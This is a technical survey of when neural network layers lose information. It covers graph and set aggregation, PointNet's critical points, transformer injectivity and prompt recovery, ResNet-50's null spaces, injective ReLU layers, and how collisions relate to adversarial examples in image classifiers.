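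They also tested graph networks on 600 graphs. With an analytic activation function and a single number per node, the networks separated all the nodes that the Weisfeiler-Lehman test separates. Networks with rectifiers failed on 17 graphs when each node had one number, and on none when each had 100. But the closest pair of nodes that the analytic networks separated differed by only about 0.0000001, barely more than the rounding error of a 32-bit floating-point number near 1. The typical difference was around 0.1.

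Davidson and Dym (2024), in *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks*, measured how fast the outputs converge as two inputs approach each other. For the hardest pairs of inputs a small distance ε apart, the gap between the outputs, averaged over random weights, shrinks roughly like ε^α. The best value of α is 1. For sums with rectifiers, α is 3/2 if the layer's random constants cover the range of the data. For sums with smooth activation functions, α is at least n, the maximum number of elements.

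As an extreme example, they built two different multisets of 16 numbers whose sums of kth powers are equal for k = 1 to 15. Halving every number in both multisets halves the distance between them but divides the gap between the smooth network's outputs by about 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A wide layer of rectifiers, which is not injective, can therefore separate some difficult pairs better than an injective smooth layer.

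A graph network aggregates in every layer, so the problem gets worse with depth. Davidson and Dym constructed pairs of trees that the Weisfeiler-Lehman test distinguishes in three rounds, and trained networks to classify them. Three standard designs, including the one Xu and colleagues had proposed as maximally powerful, scored 50 per cent, no better than chance. A network that sorts the neighbours' values and takes a weighted sum of the sorted list scored 100 per cent.

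Sorting gave a modest advantage on ordinary data, raising accuracy on the chemical dataset NCI1, for example, from 82.7 to 83.6 per cent. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) describes another bi-Lipschitz aggregation, with a running time similar to that of a sum.

### PointNet's critical points

*PointNet* (2016) introduced a network of the same name that recognises objects from point clouds. The classifier applies the same small network h to every point to get K numbers per point (1,024 in practice), then takes the maximum of each number over all points. The final layers receive only these K maxima, called the global feature.

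For example, let h map each point (a, b) in the plane to (a, −a, b, −b). The four maxima then determine the right, left, top and bottom edges of the smallest axis-aligned box around the cloud. One point on each edge is enough to fix the box, so at most four points are needed, and removing the others doesn't change the maxima. Adding points inside the box doesn't change them either. The outline of an axis-aligned square therefore has the same global feature as the same square filled with points, although the two look different.

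In the general theorem, every cloud likewise contains a critical set of at most K points that alone determines the global feature. The cloud's upper-bound shape consists of all positions p where no entry of h(p) exceeds the corresponding entry of the global feature. Any cloud that contains the critical set and stays within the upper-bound shape gives the same global feature, and so the same classification.

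The bound is of little practical use, because the experiments used clouds of 1,024 points and K was also 1,024. The critical set is smaller when one point supplies several of the maxima, and in the published pictures the critical points form a rough skeleton of the object. The complete PointNet also contains two small alignment networks that rotate or otherwise transform the data. These take maxima over all points, so in the complete network a change must leave those maxima unchanged too.

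In the supplement to *PointNet*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2017) deleted random points from point clouds and measured the network's accuracy on ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer models of objects in 40 categories. They compared it with VoxNet, which first converts the point cloud into a grid of 32 × 32 × 32 cells.

| Points deleted | PointNet accuracy (%) | VoxNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
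| None | 87.1 | 86.3 |
| 50% | 83.3 | 46.0 |
| 75% | 74.0 | 18.5 |
| 87.5% | 59.2 | 13.3 |
| 93.75% | 33.2 | 10.2 |

Random deletion also removes critical points, so the global feature usually changes somewhat. The experiment shows that the classifier tolerates such changes, which the theorem does not cover, but not how much of this tolerance comes from the maximum, since the two networks differ in many other ways. In a more controlled comparison on complete clouds, *PointNet* reports 87.1 per cent accuracy for the maximum, 83.8 per cent for the average and 83.0 per cent for an attention-weighted sum.

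By contrast, adding a single point outside the upper-bound shape raises at least one of the maxima, and the other points cannot dilute its effect, however many there are. PointNet's accuracy stayed above 80 per cent when a fifth of the points were random outliers, but only if its training data had also contained outliers.

Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025), in *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions*, compared the sum, maximum and mean by their Lipschitz constants. A map's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Suppose every collection has exactly M vectors, and the distance between two collections is the smallest total distance obtainable by pairing up their elements. The constant is then 1 for the sum and the maximum, and 1/M for the mean. Moving one of 1,024 vectors by a distance of 1 can therefore move the sum or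 the maximum by 1, but the mean by less than 0.001.

### Attention and averaged token vectors

Attention, the central operation of transformers, is a weighted average. It gives each element vᵢ a score, turns the scores into weights αᵢ with a softmax and outputs Σ αᵢvᵢ. Like the mean, attention without positional information gives the same output when every element is duplicated, because each copy gets half the original weight.

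Attention can react more strongly than the mean to a small change, because changing an element can also change the weights. Suppose the score of a vector is its first coordinate, and the collection consists of (0, 0) and (0, 100). Both scores are 0, so the weights are equal and the output is (0, 50). Raising the first coordinate of (0, 0) to 0.1 changes the weights to about 0.525 and 0.475, which lowers the second coordinate of the output by about 2.5, to 47.5. With 1,000 in place of 100, the same change would move the output by about 25. A layer can therefore ignore some changes entirely and still amplify others, with no fixed limit on the factor. Nikolentzos and Skianis prove that some attention functions of this kind have no finite Lipschitz constant under any of the three distances they studied.

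Averaging is also a common way to compute text embeddings, which represent each passage by one vector so that a search engine can compare passages by meaning. This method averages the vectors of the passage's tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. If each token always has the same vector, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get exactly the same embedding.

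In a transformer, position codes and attention make each token's vector depend on its position and the surrounding tokens, so the two averages normally differ. The averaging step is still many-to-one. For 100 tokens with 768 numbers each, it reduces 76,800 numbers to 768, so changes along 76,032 independent directions do not affect the average. However, these directions lie in the space of token vectors, where most points do not correspond to any text.

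### Why language models can be injective on text

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard transformer language model almost surely gives every prompt a different internal vector, although its components are many-to-one. The theorem concerns the vector at the last token, which the model uses to predict the next token. The vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last vector depends on the complete prompt. For example, two prompts that begin with the same five tokens have identical vectors at those positions.

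The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, analytic components such as GELU, and starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution. The proof takes two different prompts and considers which weights would give them the same output. For example, if a model has a single weight w and its outputs for the two prompts are 3w and w², the outputs are equal only when w is 0 or 3. A weight drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being exactly 0 or 3.

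In a real model, the squared distance between the two prompts' vectors is an analytic function of all the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve in a plane. A single setting of the weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in an early token, for instance, one can set an attention head to copy information about that token to the last position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that make any pair collide also form a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues show that a finite number of gradient-descent steps almost surely does not end in this set.

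The proof does not cover rectifiers because they are not analytic. max(0, w) and max(0, 2w) are equal for every negative w, which is half of all possible weights.

The result is compatible with many-to-one layers because text is discrete. For example, the map from (x, y) to x + √2·y is many-to-one on the whole plane, since it sends (√2, 0) and (0, 1) to the same number, but it is injective on pairs of whole numbers, because no two such pairs differ by a multiple of (√2, −1). Prompts resemble the whole-number pairs because each token has one of a finite list of vectors, so the prompts form a finite set of separate points in a continuous space. For almost all weights, no two of these points map to the same output.

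Collisions elsewhere in the input space are unavoidable. A prompt of T tokens enters the model as T vectors of d numbers, while the last-token vector has only d numbers, and a continuous map from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one cannot be injective. Someone who could set the token vectors freely could therefore make two different inputs collide, but someone who can only type text is limited to the model's fixed list of token vectors.

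Nikolaou and colleagues searched for collisions in several language models by comparing the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together and added every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave, by their count, more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions.

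They also recovered text from the vectors. Their algorithm finds the first token by trying candidates until the resulting vector matches, then repeats this for each later token. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. The algorithm needs the vectors at every position of a layer. The theorem implies that the last vector alone identifies the prompt, but doesn't provide an efficient way to recover the prompt from that vector.

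The map x + √2·y can give close outputs for different inputs, since (7, 0) gives 7 and (0, 5) gives about 7.07. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, examined this in Llama and Qwen models by dividing the distance between two prompts' last-token vectors by the number of tokens in which the prompts differ. For the hardest pairs, this ratio fell as the prompts got longer.

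Rounding the weights has a different effect from rounding the activations. Nikolaou and colleagues stored the weights with 4 or 8 bits each, which gives a slightly different model, and found no collisions. Von Strauss rounded the activations, which is itself a many-to-one step, and found no collisions with 8 bits but a small number with 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

The theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers store them with finite precision, so some long prompts must share a last-token vector. A vector of 4,096 32-bit numbers can take at most 2¹³¹⁰⁷² values, while a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2¹³⁵⁷⁰⁰ different prompts of 8,000 tokens. This count doesn't identify the colliding prompts, most of which would be random strings of tokens.

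A language model's prediction is many-to-one, like that of the digit classifier with its ten labels, because there are far more prompts than tokens. The model can therefore make an invariance-based error in its prediction even though its internal representations of different prompts don't collide.

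## Theory: when a collision inside the network can be reached from the input

A hidden layer can map two different activation vectors to the same output. This makes two network inputs collide only if each vector comes from some input.

Suppose the earlier layers map an input x to activations v, and the next layer gives the same output for v and v + φ. A collision then needs a second input x′ that the earlier layers map to v + φ. Ozbulak and colleagues state this condition in the proof of their first lemma. It always holds in the first layer, where x′ is x + φ. In later layers, finding x′ means solving a nonlinear equation that may have no solution. They add that a solution exists if v lies in the interior of the set of reachable activations. Every small enough change to v is then reachable, so one can shrink φ until v + φ is reachable too.

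For example, suppose the first layer copies a number x into the pair (x, x) and the second adds the two entries. Changing the pair by (1, −1) leaves the sum the same but makes the entries unequal, and no input produces such a pair. The network as a whole maps x to 2x, which is injective. If the second layer subtracts instead, changing the pair by (1, 1) leaves the output the same. This change turns (3, 3) into (4, 4), which the input 4 produces, so the inputs 3 and 4 collide. In fact, the network maps every input to 0.

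For a linear layer A₁ followed by a linear layer A₂, Chen and colleagues show that the reachable changes are the vectors in the null space of A₂ that A₁ can also produce. Suppose the layers turn 10 numbers into 100 and then into 20. The null space of A₂ has at least 80 dimensions, but A₁ can only produce activations in a 10-dimensional subspace. Since 80 + 10 is less than 100, the two subspaces meet only at zero for typical weights, and the network has no collisions. With 5 outputs instead of 20, the null space has 95 dimensions, and the two subspaces typically share 95 + 10 − 100 = 5 dimensions.

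In *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks*, Brown, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) prove that most common networks, restricted to bounded inputs and shifted so that a reference input gives zero, are equivalent to an injective map followed by a linear layer. If the network has n inputs and m outputs, the injective map produces m + n numbers, so the linear layer always has n null directions, even if the network is injective. Null directions in a hidden layer therefore do not imply that two inputs collide.

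For example, the function |x| can be written as the injective map from x to (|x|/2, 0.866x), followed by a linear layer that doubles the first entry and drops the second. The inputs 3 and −3 become (1.5, 2.6) and (1.5, −2.6), which differ only in the dropped entry and therefore collide. The linear layer would also map (1.5, 0) to the same output, but no input produces that point.

### Collisions near a given input

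The Jacobian of the map from the input to a chosen layer shows directly how small input changes affect that layer, so one doesn't have to trace a hidden change back to the input. If the Jacobian has the same rank r everywhere near x, then by the constant rank theorem, the inputs near x that produce the same activations as x form a smooth surface of dimension n − r, where n is the input dimension.

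For example, the Jacobian of x² + y² is (2x, 2y), which has rank 1 everywhere except at the origin. Near (3, 4), the inputs with output 25 form an arc of a circle, which has dimension 2 − 1 = 1. At the origin the rank is 0, so the rule would give dimension 2, but the origin is the only input with output 0. The rule fails there because the rank is not constant near the origin.

The rule is exact for networks built from convolutions, rectifiers and pooling. Their input space divides into regions within which the same rectifiers are active and the same entry is the largest in each max-pooling window. Inside a region, the network computes Ax + b for a fixed matrix A. Behrmann and colleagues write A as the product of the weight matrices, with the rows of inactive units set to zero. In a plain chain of layers, the rank of A therefore cannot exceed the number of active units in any layer. Adding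 a vector from the null space of A to x gives a collision as long as the new input stays in the same region.

Behrmann and colleagues computed such matrices for 50 test images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour pictures, in small convolutional networks without pooling or skip connections. They measured the singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches changes along its main directions. In the wider of two networks, the number of non-zero singular values fell sharply at the sixth layer, which shrinks the grid. In the narrower one, it fell at the fifth. Through the first five layers of the wider network, the small singular values decreased while the largest grew. Changes to the input in some directions therefore had a weaker and weaker effect before any lost their effect completely.

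### Why fewer outputs always mean collisions

Brouwer's invariance of domain theorem implies that no continuous map to fewer dimensions is injective. The theorem is that a continuous injective map from n dimensions to n dimensions sends open sets to open sets, where an open set contains a small ball around each of its points. Suppose a continuous map from three dimensions to two were injective. Adding a third output that is always zero would keep it continuous and injective, but all its outputs would then lie in a plane. A plane contains no three-dimensional ball, so the outputs could not form an open set, which contradicts the theorem.

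Continuity is essential. Interleaving the decimal digits of two numbers, so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324, combines them into one number without losing information, but the result jumps when a digit rolls over. The usual layers of a network are continuous, so they cannot avoid collisions this way.

The theorem also applies to an arbitrarily small ball of inputs, so arbitrarily close to any given image, there are two different inputs that collide at any given layer with fewer numbers than the image. The image itself need not be one of them. For example, no other point has the same value as the origin under x² + y². The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the pair, and a person might not be able to tell the two inputs apart.

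### The dimensions of ResNet-50

ResNet-50 takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels. After an initial convolution and max pooling, it has four stages, each made of several blocks with skip connections.

| Output of | Grid and channels | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 × 64 | 802,816 |
| Max pooling | 56 × 56 × 64 | 200,704 |
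| Stage 1 | 56 × 56 × 256 | 802,816 |
| Stage 2 | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 |
| Stage 3 | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 200,704 |
| Stage 4 | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 100,352 |
| Global average pooling | 2,048 | 2,048 |

Stage 4, the last stage, is the first to hold fewer numbers than the image, so invariance of domain guarantees collisions only from there on. For all images except those on the border between two regions, the set of images with the same stage 4 output has at least 150,528 − 100,352 = 50,176 dimensions. The set with the same output after global average pooling has at least 148,480.

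The table lists only points where a single array carries everything that later layers receive. Activations inside a block can be much smaller. For example, the middle layers of a stage 3 block hold 14 × 14 × 256 = 50,176 numbers, so they must have collisions, but the skip connection can preserve the difference between two images that collide there.

The sizes also rule out Ozbulak and colleagues' interior condition at the first convolution. Its outputs form a set of at most 150,528 dimensions in a space of 802,816, and such a set has no interior. An unregistered change in the next layer may still be reachable, but this has to be shown another way.

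Invariance of domain applies to continuous brightness values, but image files usually store each number with 8 bits, which allows 2¹²⁰⁴²²⁴ different images. The 2,048 averages, stored with 32 bits each, can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ combinations of values, so some different stored images must have the same 2,048 averages. The stage 4 output can take up to 2³²¹¹²⁶⁴ combinations, more than the number of images, so collisions between stored images are not guaranteed there.

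### Earlier collisions from rectifiers and max pooling

Rectifiers and max pooling can cause collisions before the last stage, even in layers with more activations than pixels, because they can reduce the number of independent directions. Suppose a layer computes x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ from the input (x₁, x₂) and then applies a rectifier. The input (−1, 3) gives (0, 3, 2), and the last two numbers are enough to recover both x₁ and x₂. But (2, −3) and (2, −4) both give (2, 0, 0), and every input near (−1, −2) gives (0, 0, 0).

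In ResNet-50, a rectifier comes before the max pooling, so each of the 200,704 pooled outputs is either zero or a copy of a positive activation. Because the 3 × 3 windows overlap, up to four outputs can copy the same activation. The pooling therefore preserves at most as many independent directions as there are different positive activations copied.

The image's 150,528 numbers are exactly three quarters of the 200,704 pooled outputs. If more than a quarter of those outputs are zeros or repeats, the Jacobian has a null space, and the image has close neighbours with exactly the same pooled activations, unless it lies on the border between two regions. The same is true at stage 3, which also has 200,704 outputs and a rectifier after its final addition, if more than a quarter of its outputs are zero. One can check both conditions for any photograph by counting the zeros and repeats.

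### Overlapping patches in the first convolution

Ozbulak and colleagues report collisions even earlier, in ResNet-50's first convolution, although its output is more than five times as large as its input. The layer applies 64 filters to patches of 7 × 7 pixels in three colours, or 147 numbers. A single patch can therefore change in at least 147 − 64 = 83 independent directions without affecting the filters' responses to it. Ozbulak and colleagues count 84 such directions, so only 63 of the filters are linearly independent, at least to within rounding.

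The patches start two pixels apart, so horizontal neighbours share five of their seven columns. A change to the whole picture leaves the layer's output unchanged only if the part of the change inside every patch lies in those 84 dimensions. The changes to neighbouring patches must therefore match on the pixels they share.

A strip of pixels shows how this can fail. Let each patch have three pixels a, b and c, and let the two filters compute 2a − b and 3a − c. The only changes to a patch that leave both outputs the same are multiples of (1, 2, 3). If the patches don't overlap, adding 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 to a strip of six pixels doesn't change any output. If the patches start one pixel apart, the same addition changes the second patch by (2, 3, 1) and its outputs by 1 and 5.

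No other non-zero change works either. The first patch would have to change by s(1, 2, 3) and the second by t(1, 2, 3). The two shared pixels match only if 2s = t and 3s = 2t, so s and t must both be zero.

Chen and colleagues treat the convolution as one large matrix that acts on the whole picture, which accounts for the overlaps between patches. They conclude that a convolution with at least as many outputs as inputs has no null directions. ResNet-50's first convolution produces 64 outputs for every 2 × 2 block of pixels, which contains only 12 numbers. A change along a null direction must leave every output the same, which gives one equation per output. These equations far outnumber the pixel values, and for typical weights only the zero change satisfies them all.

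Their corollary requires independent filters that are at least as wide as the step between patches, but the proof also assumes that the columns of the large matrix are independent, which doesn't follow from the other requirements. In the strip example without padding, replacing the second filter with 4a − c makes (1, 2, 4) the unregistered patch direction. Adding 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 to the six pixels then leaves all eight outputs unchanged, even though there are more outputs than pixels. Such coincidences are unlikely in trained weights, but excluding them requires computing the rank of the large matrix.

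Ozbulak and colleagues write the input to a convolution as a matrix with one row per patch and add the same null vector to every row. The matrix product stays the same, as they say. But when patches overlap, the rows contain several copies of each pixel, and the altered matrix corresponds to an image only if all copies of a pixel change by the same amount. A pixel in the third column of one patch is in the first column of the next, so two different entries of the null vector would have to be added to it at once.

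The main text of their article describes no step that makes the copies agree. Tiling the picture with the 7 × 7 pattern would not be enough, because the pattern repeats every seven pixels while the patches start every two, so only about one patch in 49 would line up with it.

They nevertheless report that ResNet-50 gives exactly the same output for an image and its altered version. They also tested inputs made by repeating each of the 84 null vectors, and the largest activations they plot, in the first convolution and in later blocks, stay below 0.000000000000015. These results would be strong evidence if they came from ordinary pictures in an unmodified network, but they do not explain in the main text how they turned the repeated vectors into a picture or whether the patches kept their two-pixel step.

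The values for the later blocks are also hard to interpret. ResNet-50's batch normalisation adds learned constants, so even an all-zero output from the first convolution would normally produce non-zero activations later. The plot may show differences between two runs. A direct test would be to run the original and altered pictures through a standard ResNet-50 and compare the outputs of its first convolution.

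In their experiments, Chen and colleagues increased the step of the first convolution, which reduces the number of outputs. For example, on a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 numbers, 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels with a step of six and the usual padding would produce 6 × 6 × 64 = 2,304 outputs and leave at least 768 null directions. Their count is correct for such a layer but does not apply to a standard ResNet-50.

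The uncertainty is only about where collisions begin in networks with overlapping patches. It does not affect vision transformers such as DeiT-Tiny, because their patches do not overlap, and ResNet-50 has collisions from stage 4 onwards either way.

### When a rectifier layer is injective

*Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact condition for when a layer that computes max(0, Wx) entry by entry is one-to-one. For every input x, the rows of W whose product with x is zero or positive must span the whole input space. The condition is hard to check for large layers because the number of regions to examine can grow exponentially.

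The layer therefore needs at least twice as many outputs as inputs. Take an input x whose product with every row is non-zero, so that each row is active at exactly one of x and −x. If the layer has n inputs, it needs at least n active rows at x for every small change to x to change the output. It needs another n at −x, which makes at least 2n in total. For a single input, the rows 1 and −1 achieve this minimum, mapping 3 to (3, 0) and −3 to (0, 3). In general, any n linearly independent rows achieve it when combined with a negative multiple of each.

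If the layer also adds constants before the rectifier, it is injective whenever the rows with non-negative constants meet the condition. Puthawala and colleagues state that this is also necessary, but there are counterexamples, such as the layer that turns x into (max(0, x − 1), max(0, 2 − x)). This layer is injective, although only its second unit has a non-negative constant and that unit alone does not meet the condition. The twofold minimum still holds with constants, because they become negligible for very large inputs.

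A layer with random weights needs more outputs per input to be injective. If the weights are independent and normally distributed, then as the number of inputs grows, the probability that the layer is injective tends to 1 if it has at least 10.5 times as many outputs as inputs, and to 0 if it has at most 3.3 times as many. Earlier work had found a factor of 2.1 sufficient to recover one fixed input. Puthawala and colleagues tested that factor with images of handwritten digits and built inputs that pointed away from the average row of the weight matrix. Too few rows were active for these inputs, so each had the same output as infinitely many nearby inputs.

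All these results concern injectivity on the entire input space, including negative and arbitrarily large values. Pixel values are bounded, so large enough biases could keep every unit active for every image, and a layer that takes pixels as input therefore doesn't need the twofold expansion to be injective on images. ResNet-50's first convolution expands its input by a factor of 5.3, which allows injectivity but does not guarantee it.

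*Globally injective and bijective neural operators* (2023) extends the spanning condition to networks whose inputs and outputs are functions instead of lists of numbers. It also proposes leaky ReLU as an injective alternative to ReLU.

Behrmann and colleagues also show when the preimage of a particular output is bounded. Only the inactive rows limit movement along directions that the active rows leave free. The preimage is bounded if and only if, for every such direction, moving far enough would switch on an inactive unit.

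With two free directions, three inactive rows that point 120 degrees apart confine the preimage to a triangle, while two inactive rows that require x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 leave an unbounded quarter of the plane. The preimage can also be a single point when directions remain free, but only if the limits meet in one point, which Behrmann and colleagues consider very unlikely in practice.

For deeper layers, one must also know which activations the previous layer can produce. If the previous layer ends in a rectifier, x₁ and x₂ cannot be negative, and the unbounded quarter-plane shrinks to a square with sides of length 1. The earlier layers may not be able to produce every point in that square.

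### Injectivity across many layers

Puthawala and colleagues prove that an injective network does not need to double the number of activations at every rectifier layer, which would expand the input 1,024 times over ten layers. After an injective expansion, a random linear map can reduce the activations to 2n + 1 numbers, where n is the input dimension, and the result is almost surely still injective.

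The reachable activations of an injective network with n inputs form an n-dimensional surface, usually a curved one. The differences between distinct points on this surface fill at most 2n dimensions, so the null space of a random linear map to 2n + 1 numbers typically contains none of them. The map can therefore have thousands of null directions without sending any two reachable activations to the same output.

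With one input (n = 1), the surface is a curve. A curve in a plane can cross itself, and a slight nudge moves the crossing without removing it. In three dimensions, which is 2n + 1, a slight nudge usually separates the two strands. ResNet-50 has 150,528 inputs, so 2n + 1 is 301,057. Max pooling and stage 3 each output 200,704 numbers, which is between n and 2n + 1, and neither theorem shows whether collisions exist in that range. Stages 1 and 2 each output more than 301,057 numbers, but ResNet-50's trained layers do not follow the construction in the theorem, so it doesn't guarantee injectivity there either.

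Puthawala and colleagues also prove that injective rectifier networks with at least 2n + 1 outputs can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs, including functions that are not injective. For example, an ordinary network with a single input x can be made injective by adding two outputs, α·max(0, x) and α·max(0, −x), which identify x exactly for any positive α. With α = 0.000000001, the network is injective but responds to x almost exactly as before.

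One experiment used injective layers in an image generator that turned lists of 256 random numbers into pictures of faces. The generator satisfied the spanning condition by using pairs of filters with opposite signs. Its pictures scored about as well as those of an ordinary generator. When a second network recovered the random numbers from the pictures, their distribution was closer to the original than with the ordinary generator.

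### Recovering a signal from pooled features

Pooling also doesn't have to lose information if the layer before it produces enough overlapping measurements. Bruna, Szlam and Le Cun (2014), in *Signal recovery from Pooling Representations*, study a linear map whose outputs are divided into separate pools. Each pool outputs the sum of its absolute values, the square root of its sum of squares, or its largest absolute value. Without a rectifier, x and −x always give the same result, so x can be recovered only up to its sign at best.

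For example, with pools of a single number, the absolute values |x₁| and |x₂| are 3 and 1 for both (3, 1) and (3, −1). Adding the measurement |x₁ + x₂| separates them, because it is 4 for the first and 2 for the second. These three measurements determine any pair of numbers up to a common sign.

Bruna and colleagues prove that, with independent, normally distributed weights, an N-dimensional input can almost surely be recovered up to its sign from at least 4N pools that take the sum or the maximum. If the pools take the root of the sum of squares, 2N − 1 are enough. The number of entries in each pool does not affect these thresholds, but it does affect how stable the recovery is. Bruna and colleagues describe pooling as keeping "what" is present and discarding "where" it is, but their theorem shows that enough pooled values can also determine the "where".

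ResNet-50 does not meet these conditions. An image of 150,528 numbers would need 602,112 max-pooled outputs, three times as many as the network has. Its weights are trained rather than random, and it applies a rectifier before pooling, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem shows that max pooling can preserve an image up to its sign, but not that it does so in ResNet-50.

In experiments, Bruna and colleagues recovered handwritten digits and small image patches with an algorithm that alternates between estimating the entries inside each pool and estimating the input. The three kinds of pooling were about equally hard to invert, and a rectifier before pooling made recovery easier. With a rectifier, x and −x activate different units, so they can be told apart.

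### Residual blocks

A residual block computes x + g(x), where g stands for the layers that the skip connection bypasses. Adding g(x) can cause a collision. For example, if g(x) = −2·max(0, x), the block maps both 3 and −3 to −3.

The block is injective if g has a Lipschitz constant L below 1. Suppose two inputs x and x′ gave the same output. Then x − x′ would equal g(x′) − g(x), whose length is at most L times the distance between x and x′. Since L is below 1, that distance must be zero, so the inputs are the same.

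The same condition makes it possible to recover the block's input x from its output y = x + g(x). One starts with the estimate x = y and repeatedly replaces x with y − g(x). Each step multiplies the error by at most L. For g(x) = 0.5·max(0, x) and y = 3, the estimates are 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and so on, approaching the correct answer, 2.

ResNet-50's training does not enforce this limit on g. Its blocks also end in a rectifier, and some change the size of the activations, so its skip connections do not make it injective.

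Another design, which works for any function g, splits the activations into two halves, a and b, and outputs a and b + g(a). Because the output includes a, one can compute g(a) and subtract it to recover b, even if g is many-to-one. Behrmann and colleagues point to a network that is injective up to its last layer and was successfully trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network's inverse is very unstable, because large changes to an image in many directions have only a small effect on the activations.

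## Theory: whether lost information explains sensitivity to small changes

Losing information and reacting strongly to small changes are independent properties. Four maps of two numbers, a and b, cover every combination.

| Map | Loses b? | Output change when a rises by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100a | Yes | 1 |
| 0.01a | Yes | 0.0001 |
| (100a, b) | No | 1 |
| (0.01a, b) | No | 0.0001 |

Suppose the later layers switch to another label when the first output moves by 1. Changing a by 0.01 is then enough to switch the label with the first and third maps, while the other two need a change of 100, regardless of whether the map preserves b. The comparison requires a fixed threshold, because a later layer that divides by 10,000 would turn the first map into the second.

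Proving that a network has collisions does not prove that small changes can fool it, and an injective network can still be easy to fool. The claim that collisions cause this sensitivity requires a further premise about the weights, the data or the training.

### The part of a perturbation that acts

Any change to the input of a linear layer splits uniquely into a part in the layer's null space and a part perpendicular to it. Chen and colleagues prove that only the perpendicular part affects the output, and that it has the smallest Euclidean norm of all changes with the same effect. The second result follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The squared length of the whole change is the sum of the squared lengths of its parts, so a null-space part makes the change longer without affecting the output. An attacker whose changes are limited in Euclidean norm should therefore leave it out.

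Under a maximum-norm budget, the null-space part can help. Take a layer with weights w = (3, 1), and suppose the attacker must raise its output by 4. The change at right angles to the null space is

4w / (3² + 1²) = (1.2, 0.4).

The change (1, 1) also raises the output by 4. Its Euclidean norm is larger, at 1.41 instead of 1.26, but its maximum norm is 1 instead of 1.2. The difference between the two changes is (−0.2, 0.6), which lies in the null space because 3 × (−0.2) + 0.6 = 0. Adding it makes the change to the first number smaller and the change to the second larger, so that neither exceeds the limit. Null-space changes can similarly move part of a perturbation to other pixels when one pixel is already white and cannot get brighter.

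Allowing a null-space part gives a modest gain here. With a maximum norm of 1, the best attack moves the output by 4, and the best attack without a null-space part moves it by 3.33. Both figures depend on the size of the weights. The null-space part itself has no effect on the output.

Null directions do help explain why random noise is much less effective than a deliberate attack. Consider a linear map from the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image to ten scores. Random noise spreads evenly over all 3,072 directions, but at most ten independent directions affect the scores. On average, then, at most 10/3,072 of the noise's squared length has any effect, so the effective part is about 6 per cent as long as the noise. An attacker can put the whole perturbation into those ten directions, which gives a seventeenfold advantage over noise of the same length, before accounting for any differences in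 the weights.

Chen and colleagues measured such a gap in a ResNet-50. At the smallest size they tested, adversarial changes moved the outputs about 50 times as far as random noise did (6.2 against 0.12). At 32 times that size, the ratio was only about two. Dimension reduction widens this kind of gap by making the network less sensitive to noise, but does not by itself make the network more sensitive to the attack.

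### When a collision forces an error

Jacobsen and colleagues connect the two kinds of adversarial example by changing the starting image. An image that people read as a 3 and a classifier labels 8 can be either kind. If it was made from a correctly classified 3, the prediction changed but the true label didn't, so the example is sensitivity-based. If it was made from a correctly classified 8, the true label changed but the prediction didn't, so the example is invariance-based.

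They note that this works only if the size of the change is not limited. If the image is a slightly altered 3, it is close to the first starting point but usually far from the second. The argument describes one error in two ways. It would apply equally to a chain of injective layers that ends in a choice of label, so it does not identify lost information as the cause.

A similar argument is much stronger when two inputs produce the same hidden activations. Suppose a small change turns an image x into x′ without altering its true label, and x′ has the same activations at some layer as y, an image of another class. If each layer takes input only from the previous one, the network must give x′ and y the same label, so it misclassifies at least one of them. If it classifies x and y correctly, x′ is an ordinary sensitivity-based adversarial example, and retraining only the later layers cannot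 correct the label of x′ without making the label of y wrong.

Lost information can force a network to misclassify a slightly changed image, but only if the layer merges images of different classes and one of them lies very close to a correctly classified image. Counting the layer's null directions is not enough to tell whether such pairs exist.

Jacobsen and colleagues also propose a less direct explanation. Networks are usually trained only to predict the label, which doesn't require using every predictive feature of the image. A network may therefore rely on a few highly predictive features and not use the rest, which makes it vulnerable to changes in those few.

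Whether discarding information makes a network more sensitive to small changes depends on which information it discards. Suppose two numbers both reveal the class. The first, a, is 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, and the second, b, is 1 and −1 respectively. A classifier that uses the sign of a + b can be made to fail by changing each number by just over 0.55. Discarding b and using only the sign of a lowers that threshold to 0.1, while discarding a and using only the sign of b raises it to 1.

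### Badger's argument from dimension

Badger (2023), in *Adversarial Examples from Dimensional Invariance*, argues that the change of dimension inside a network itself causes adversarial examples. The argument starts from the observation that trained classifiers are effectively injective on their datasets, meaning that they rarely give two images the same output. Badger found that the smallest distance between any two outputs, measured as the sum of absolute differences, was 5.35 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 0.92 on MNIST, 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.016 on CIFAR-100 after removing duplicates.

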